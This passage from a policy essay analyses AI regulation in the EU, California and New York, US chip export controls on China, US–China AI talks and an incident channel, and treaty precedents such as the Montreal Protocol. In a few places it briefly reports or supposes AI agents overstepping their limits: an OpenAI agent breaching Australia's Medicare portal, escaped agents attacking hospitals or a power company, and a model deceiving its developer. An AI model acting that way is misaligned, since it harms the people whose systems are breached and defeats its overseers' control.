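But Lancieri expects different national interests and high stakes to work against harmonisation and push countries towards isolation. The United States, for example, receives much of the profit from frontier AI, while most countries receive little and still face the dangers, so they are unlikely to agree on how strict a test should be. Companies can also try to capture the process. If member countries must settle on one standard, a developer can avoid stricter rules in all of them by persuading them to choose the weakest.

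### California, New York and Congress

Something similar has happened on a smaller scale among American states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same as in California |
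| Main duty | Assess and reduce risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No | No |

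New York's legislature had passed a bill stricter than California's law. It would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, though with faster reporting. This spared developers from conflicting state rules, but it removed most of what had made New York's bill stricter.

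A $1 million penalty under SB 53 is about ten minutes' revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year. The law relies more on disclosure, where California has an advantage over the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The EU's research exemption may leave out such models.

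The California law also has a gap, because it requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so it would be reportable only on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

Many companies and Republicans want federal law to override, or pre-empt, such state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

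Later proposals offered more in return for overriding state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would override only laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group still objected that the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also override state laws but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

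Pre-emption can weaken or strengthen regulation. The moratorium would have blocked the state laws without replacing them, while the Senate draft would have given the federal government a power that neither California nor New York has.

In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe. Trump can still veto a bill, so a federal standard before 2029 probably needs his agreement or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

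### The limits of one jurisdiction's law

Each government can regulate the parts of the industry it can reach. The EU can set conditions for models sold in Europe, some of which will change the product everywhere. California and the US government can also inspect offices, question staff and regulate models that a company never sells. Federal law could slow American developers down together, which the EU cannot do because those developers could launch in Europe later.

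Restricting market access is a weak defence against the most serious harms, because an AI agent can attack a European hospital even if it is not sold in Europe. If the Commission took a dangerous model off the market, Europeans would lose access to it but could still be harmed by people using it elsewhere. The Commission also cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

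A Chinese developer that sells mainly at home is hard to regulate or sue from abroad. To restrain such a developer, foreign governments need either the Chinese government's cooperation or control over something the developer has to import.

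## US chip export controls as a means of competing and of bargaining

Advanced AI chips are the import Chinese developers need most. The US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, and these export controls are the main way one state has tried to shape another's AI development without its consent. Some supporters only want to keep the United States ahead. Others hope the controls will also give American developers time to be careful, or give Washington something to trade for a slowdown in Chinese AI development.

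### Why the controls target chips

Chips are easier to control than algorithms and datasets, which anyone can copy, or engineers, who can change employers. They are physical objects that officials can count and stop at a border. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, in data centres too large to hide easily. Their production also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines that TSMC uses. US rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so pressure on these companies can limit the supply almost everywhere. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for Anthropic, called chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

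The idea of controlling AI through compute came from researchers who worried about misuse by anyone, and its focus narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022, according to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo in The Cairo Review.

### Four years of tightening and loosening

According to The Wire China (2025), President Joe Biden's staff spent two years preparing the first controls. They knew that the rules might hurt Nvidia's sales and that they would need allies to comply, especially Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment.

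| Date | Change | Effect on China's supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New performance limits, which caught chips that Nvidia had designed to pass the first ones | Tighter |
| December 2024 | More Chinese companies and more chipmaking tools added | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | None; the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 |
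| April 2025 | Block on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
| August 2025 | H20 sales resume, with 15% of revenue going to the US Treasury | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200, with a 25% share | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips that Chinese companies use remotely | Tighter |

The relaxations of 2025 changed the purpose of the controls. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that Trump first wanted 20% of the H20 revenue and settled for 15% after negotiating with Huang. Paying the Treasury a share of the revenue does not reduce any danger in selling the chips to a rival.

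Chinese authorities have discouraged purchases of US chips. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China's internet regulator again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips in September 2025. When Trump approved H200 sales to China, FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reported that the Chinese authorities planned to limit purchases and keep some chips out of subsidy programmes. An opinion article in The Washington Times says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later testified that no H200 sale was final and that Chinese policy was an obstacle.

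Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips rented them in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need about 13 months to carry out 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one job between them.

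The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government fears that some of the chips would end up in China. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

### A small gap in models and a large one in chips

Chinese models have stayed close to American ones throughout. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%. It also quotes an assessment by the bank JPMorgan that open-weight models released in the summer of 2026, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, came close to the American frontier and cost much less to run. American developers have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap is probably wider.

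Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one. That advantage gives the US a lead of only months, partly because once one developer has shown that a method works, others can follow at lower cost by skipping the experiments that failed. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers have also adapted through efficient models, better software and chips that complied with the export rules.

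Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips, so a small gap between US and Chinese models does not show that the controls failed. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. According to The Cairo Review, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power.

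The future gap in computing power depends on Chinese chip factories as well as US export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese firms may rent American chips through US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
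| Strict enforcement on smuggling and remote access, and no H200 licences | 12 | 17 | 5 |

For any given level of Chinese chip production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead in computing power. But Huang and others who favour selling chips to China argue that controls push China to make its own. If they are right, and Chinese production grows fast under strict controls and slowly under loose ones, the United States would have five times China's computing power in 2030 under either policy, but its companies would have lost the sales under the strict one. Abiri cites a report that the restrictions would cost Nvidia $8 billion in a single quarter.

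### Smuggling and distillation

Controls on physical goods encourage smuggling. US officials investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department delayed restricting the company for months, until it listed Megaspeed and six other entities in Southeast Asia on 23 November 2026. Rhodium considers closing such routes a precondition for either of its two policies, because a government can't withhold or ration a supply it doesn't control.

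Distillation lets a developer gain some of a stronger model's ability without smuggling chips or paying for the research behind that model. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The questions look much like ordinary use, and the stronger model runs in its owner's data centres, where chip controls are irrelevant.

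Qi reports that in September 2026 Amodei urged the US government to crack down on alleged distillation by Chinese developers. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. It is unclear how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation.

If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, an American slowdown would slow China as well, because its developers would have less to copy. If they mainly rely on their own research, they would keep going and catch up. Either way, restricting chips may slow the next Chinese model but can't stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026).

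### Whether a lead makes the leader careful

Amodei has long supported export controls while also worrying about AI races. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the two positions "aren't really opposed", because he worried about a race in which the United States and China were evenly matched. Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls protect their advantage in compute. As an American developer with Chinese competitors, Anthropic also benefits commercially from the controls.

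The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this argument but also shows how it could fail. When capabilities are public, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. A lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 give a safety level of 0.5. Doubling the lead would allow full safety, but if the controls that doubled the lead also doubled the enmity, the safety level would stay at 0.5.

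*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) proves that a leader moving more slowly than the follower's own research will lose its lead unless it finishes first. Suppose the United States is three months ahead and slows to half speed. If China continues at full speed, it catches up after six months. If a shortage of chips holds China to 70% of full speed, it needs 15 months. Controls could therefore more than double the time available for safety work, provided that American developers use it that way.

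Export controls do not require US AI companies to slow down. A national lead over China does not give any one company a lead over its American rivals, and Amodei estimates that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even if China is short of chips, OpenAI can't slow down if it expects Google to overtake it. The argument that the controls give companies room to slow down therefore works only if something else, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period, also restrains US companies.

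Parrack thinks the United States has enough of a lead in chips to exercise such restraint. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so its lead in compute increasingly lets it progress faster. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States could not. If the United States had nine times as much compute but split it equally among five companies, each company would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. The case for restraint also weakens if the export controls fail.

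### Whether controls make the rival race

The opposing theory is that controls make China more determined to race and less willing to cooperate. The Cairo Review's essay argues that the controls have blocked progress towards international safety rules, which cannot work without China. Triolo also warns that if both governments believe whichever builds AGI first will dominate the other, the one that thinks it is falling behind might attack data centres, or China might move against Taiwan and its chip factories. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop alone, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

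China has reacted to the controls in some of the ways predicted. It restricted exports of rare earths and other minerals that Western manufacturers need, and Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the October 2022 rules "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. But the government was already aiming to replace foreign chips in its 2015 plan, *Made in China 2025*. China's reluctance to buy the H20 and H200 suggests that lifting the controls now would not restore its dependence on US chips, whether or not the controls ended it.

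There is less evidence that the controls have made China race towards AI that surpasses humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges that China may not be racing now, but warns that it may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold.

Chinese officials treat American calls for caution as part of an effort to contain China. In his September essay, Amodei called for an AI slowdown and for Washington to end sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry took this as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed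 out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

The telecoms expert Ma Jihua doubted that any American company would really slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he told Qi. These comments appeared in the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper that chooses experts who support the official line, so they are better evidence of how Beijing presents the issue than of what Chinese researchers privately think. A more detached commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes Washington's mixed messages on chips to a conflict between keeping its technological lead and keeping access to foreign markets.

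### Trading the threat of throttling for a slowdown

Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking coordination with China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose making the controls part of the bargain. They argue that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development further to obtain a slowdown that binds both countries.

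A freeze would suit the leader better than the follower. If both countries stopped today, the United States would keep its better models and ninefold compute advantage, and could pull away again when the freeze ended. China would give up its chance to catch up. Hypothetical values for China illustrate what a threat could and could not change.

| Outcome | Value to China |
| --- | --- |
| No deal, present chip supply | 30 |
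| No deal, throttled supply | 15 |
| Mutual slowdown that lets China draw level | 25 |
| Mutual slowdown that fixes China in second place | 10 |
| China slows down, but the United States throttles it anyway | 5 |

Without a threat, carrying on is worth 30 to China, so it prefers that to either deal. A credible threat lowers the value of carrying on to 15, so China would accept the deal worth 25 but still refuse the one worth 10. The threat therefore works only when combined with an offer that China values more than carrying on under the threat.

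China must also believe that complying will spare it. In this example, it should accept the better deal only if it thinks the United States is more than 50% likely to keep its side, because at 50% the deal's expected value is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 5 = 15. The record since April 2025 gives it little reason for confidence. Washington blocked the H20, allowed it for a fee, allowed a better chip and then restricted rentals, without any change in Chinese safety policy. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replying that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

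The threat weakens as Chinese factories improve. If domestic chips raised the value of continuing under throttling from 15 to more than 25, China would refuse the better deal too. China can also retaliate by using its control of minerals, and Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep the United States from committing fully to strict controls. A deal that let China catch up would also be risky for the United States, because a smaller lead leaves less time to respond if China secretly breaks the agreement.

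In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend instead that the two governments leave export controls out of their AI talks and exchange technical advice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks. That would be easier to agree on, but it would not slow AI development in either country. In an interview with The Wire China, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby argues that the chip controls have failed and that the two countries need a safety agreement like those of the Cold War.

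Salib and Goldstein's bargain would require the United States to slow down as well. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium on AI development because the country would lose its edge over China, and Bessent stressed the importance of staying ahead. Tighter controls can make a mutual slowdown more attractive to China, but they also make it easier for US officials to believe that the United States can win without one.

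## Summits, the United Nations and the US–China talks of 2026

A slowdown that binds both the United States and China would need an agreement between them. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but they had not agreed to limit its development. Larger groups of countries have signed declarations and one treaty on AI, but none of these limits how fast anyone may develop it.

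### Four summits, from safety to growth

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three more followed in other countries.

| Summit | Main subject | Who signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier models | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration; 27 and the EU signed a ministers' statement, but China did not |
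| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, access and sustainability | About 60 countries, including China and India; the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Economic development and wider access to AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain |

None of these declarations is legally binding. At Bletchley, the signatories recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul, where 16 developers made their pledge to publish safety frameworks, ministers agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe and to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

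The Paris summit adopted no thresholds. Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States refused to sign the final statement. Britain also refused, but complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little about national security. In New Delhi, White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI altogether. The United States could still endorse the declaration there because its initiatives were voluntary.

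The change of American president in January 2025 and the growing number of participants each explain part of this shift. A country with no frontier developer has no frontier development to slow down, and may worry more about whether it can afford the technology. Some governments that had led on safety also changed their emphasis. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

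### A treaty that exempts the race

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty, called the Framework Convention, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States (under Biden), Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Canada and Japan signed later, but China has not signed.

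Countries that join must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess the systems' risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, set up independent oversight, and consider banning some uses. They also report to one another on how they apply the treaty, but it contains no fines or sanctions.

The treaty's exemptions cover most of what states compete over. National defence is outside the treaty, and countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development are mostly exempt until a system is available for use, so the treaty, like the EU's AI Act, may leave out unreleased models. The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each country can apply the treaty's duties or deal with the risks in its own way.

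Signing the treaty commits a country to little until it ratifies. The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, and by the end of 2025 too few had. Treaties are often ratified slowly, so the delay is weak evidence that governments fear losing ground by joining. Given these exemptions, joining would put a government at little disadvantage in a race with its rivals, but it would not restrain the race.

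### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews research on AI's risks and benefits and reports once a year, without recommending particular policies. The dialogue brings governments together to discuss the evidence, and its co-chairs publish a summary. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can give orders to governments or companies.

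When the UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American officials called the panel an overreach by the UN. The panel could still be useful to rivals, since governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether restraint is worthwhile. But it relies on published research, so it can say little about models that companies keep to themselves.

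The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks on 23 September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The Council can in principle bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

China supports a larger role for international institutions and has offered to host one. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology, especially with developing countries. The proposal included no limits on frontier development and no inspections.

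The offer is attractive to countries that cannot build their own frontier models. It also helps China compete, because a country that builds its services on Chinese open-weight models needs American ones less. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. China could want both safer AI and more influence over it, so self-interest alone is not a reason to dismiss the proposal. But Washington is unlikely to give an organisation based in Shanghai any authority over American developers.

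### Washington: a dialogue and an incident channel

The United States and China have also negotiated directly. Their officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement.

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York, and their teams also discussed AI there (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

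Each government published its own account of the results. Berkowitz (2026) summarises the American one in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries would create a channel for telling each other about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November. The White House added that both sides had agreed to use Trump's name for AI.

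The Chinese account includes the same two items but not the new name. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the term "artificial intelligence" throughout. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry published a one-page statement with little detail. The statement also mentioned a plan to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces.

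The missing definition of an incident matters more than the difference in names. An American company's agents breaking into a Chinese hospital would presumably count. It is less clear whether China would have to report, or would even know, that a criminal in a third country had used a Chinese open-weight model against an American hospital. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

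On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The plan included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

### Shenzhen: undefined guardrails and a military understanding

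Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he told the other leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible if Trump wants a few understandings with China and no international regulator, but he did not say so explicitly.

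The Chinese report of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump calls for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

The day after the meeting, Bessent announced an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first rule is broader. A ship's defence system that shoots down an incoming missile without waiting for an officer would break it, but probably not the second.

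Xinhua did not mention this understanding either. It may still exist, since summaries of leaders' meetings leave out a good deal, and it resembles Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons. But it covers far more weapons than that agreement, and only one side has described it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported in late November that neither government had explained how it would work. Compliance would also be very hard for a rival to check, because a weapon that waits for a human order can look the same from outside as one that does not.

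| Item | American account | Chinese account | What it obliges anyone to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next meeting by November | AI dialogue, next round in November | Meet and exchange views |
| Incident channel | Channel for "SI incidents" | Channel for AI-related incidents | Set up the channel; no published rule on when to use it |
| Minimum guardrails | Both leaders favour them, without a definition | Not in Xinhua's report | Nothing specific |
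| Humans in military decisions | Both leaders agreed | Not in Xinhua's report | Unclear, with no published text |

Whether the dialogue has met depends on whether the September talks in New York count as its first meeting. Both governments spoke of a "next" meeting in November, which implies that they do, and Roytburg also described them as a first AI dialogue. But according to Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes still described the talks as due. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session between officials.

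### Why rivals agree on warnings before limits

A country that slows down loses part of its lead if the other side cheats, but it loses much less by sending a warning. Suppose an escaped AI agent would do $500 million of damage in the other country if nobody there knew about it, and $100 million if a warning arrived at once. Suppose also that sending the warning costs the sender $20 million in embarrassment and disclosed technical details.

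Even if American companies caused four such incidents for every Chinese one, both countries would gain from exchanging warnings, and neither would have to delay training its next model. For every five incidents, the United States would spend $80 million on four warnings and save $400 million thanks to the one it received. China would spend $20 million and save $1.6 billion.

Sharing test methods similarly requires each side to give up little. If Chinese developers learn a better way to detect whether a model can help build a biological weapon, Americans are safer too. Sharing test results would be harder, because the results would reveal how capable each side's unreleased models are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, public knowledge of capabilities can also make a close race more dangerous.

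However, a country gains nothing directly from sending a warning. It sends one in the hope of receiving warnings in return, and if it keeps quiet, its rival may never find out. A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it. Australia, an American ally, waited about three months to hear that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal. Suppose developers notice 80% of incidents and report 80% of those to their government, which passes on 80% of the reports it receives. Only about half of all incidents would reach the other country. The early warning system that Michael is building for American developers could therefore improve the channel as much as diplomacy can.

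The channel could also keep an accident from looking like an attack. Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese power company, and Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington ordered it. Beijing will retaliate if it is more than 40% sure. Washington would call to explain 80% of the time after an accident, but would also make a false call 40% of the time after an attack. If it calls, Beijing's estimate that the breach was an attack falls to

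0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 33%,

and Beijing holds back. If Washington would call just as often after an attack, the call changes nothing, so the caller needs to offer evidence, such as the agents' logs.

With the same numbers, Beijing's estimate rises to 75% if nobody calls. A channel that both sides expect to work, but that nobody answers or has authority to use, could therefore be worse than having no channel. This is a practical worry because China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

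### A first step, or a substitute for one

Some analysts value the new arrangements because they could outlast the friendship between the two presidents. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts similarly thought working groups could keep disputes from escalating, even though the Washington summit had produced no breakthrough. Officials who meet regularly could also settle basic questions that a later agreement on limits would depend on, such as what counts as an incident.

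Others expect only modest steps. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she said. Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published a commentary titled *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), though the rest of the headline was a caution against dismissing the two leaders.

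The harsher criticism is that talks let both governments appear to be dealing with the danger while they carry on racing. Some evidence supports this. Six months after the leaders first discussed guardrails, they had not defined any. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the day after the meeting Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But the talks could not have displaced a slowdown, because neither government was offering one. They would do harm mainly if they reduced the pressure for stronger measures, and there is little sign yet that they have. Amodei, for example, published his proposal for a legal waiting period the same month.

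The dialogue is also tied to the rest of the relationship. Bessent, who leads on AI, is also the chief trade negotiator, and the trade truce expires in January 2027. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts expect the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improvement in relations. China has cut off talks over unrelated disputes before. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, it cancelled several military talks with the United States and suspended climate talks. An incident channel would be most useful in a crisis of that kind, but one side would also be most likely to stop answering then.

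## What treaties on ozone and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons show

Rival states have sometimes agreed to much more than an emergency communication channel. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their missile bases, and every UN member state has joined a treaty restricting the gases that damage the ozone layer. Other treaties failed, or states secretly violated them on a large scale. Researchers often look to this record for guidance on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear technology.

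### Ozone: a trade ban that nobody had to impose

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Twenty-four countries agreed in 1987 to limit them under the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989 and now has 198 members. Richer countries phased out CFCs by the end of 1995 and the rest by 2010. A UN-backed assessment in 2023 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world.

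A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have benefited from the repaired ozone layer without giving up CFCs, and could have taken over CFC production from members. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the treaty removed this incentive to stay out mainly by banning trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them.

Invented numbers show how such a ban works. Suppose there are 101 equal countries, and joining costs each one $10 million more than it gains from its own cuts. Trade in these goods with each other country is worth $200,000 to it. Without the ban, a country loses $10 million by joining, whatever the others do. With the ban, outsiders lose their trade with members, and members lose their trade with outsiders. If *k* of the other 100 countries have joined, joining is better when

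0.2*k* > 10 + 0.2(100 − *k*), so when *k* is above 75.

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each country does better by joining if enough others join. Negotiators made a large early membership more likely by having the treaty take effect only once countries with two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals had ratified it.

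Other countries also have to believe the threat. Barrett argues that this one was credible because members would have gained by carrying it out. Without a ban, CFC production would have moved to non-members and undone the members' cuts. In the end, members never had to impose the ban. By contrast, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change required a country that exceeded its limit to make up the excess later, plus 30%. The country had to impose this penalty on itself, and it could demand a generous new limit before agreeing to the next round. In 2005 Canada's emissions were 30% above its Kyoto target.

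The Montreal Protocol also made joining cheaper. Richer countries paid poorer countries' costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that for most countries the expected benefits exceeded the costs, and that some influential countries had reason to act even if no others did. The protocol therefore had an easier task than a treaty that requires countries to give up something valuable without a replacement.

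A group of countries could similarly refuse to sell AI chips or cloud computing to outsiders. Banning imports made with a forbidden AI model would be harder, because customs officers could not tell whether a foreign company had used one to design a drug, for example. The Montreal Protocol's members dropped a similar plan to ban imports made using CFCs but not containing them, because experts judged it impracticable.

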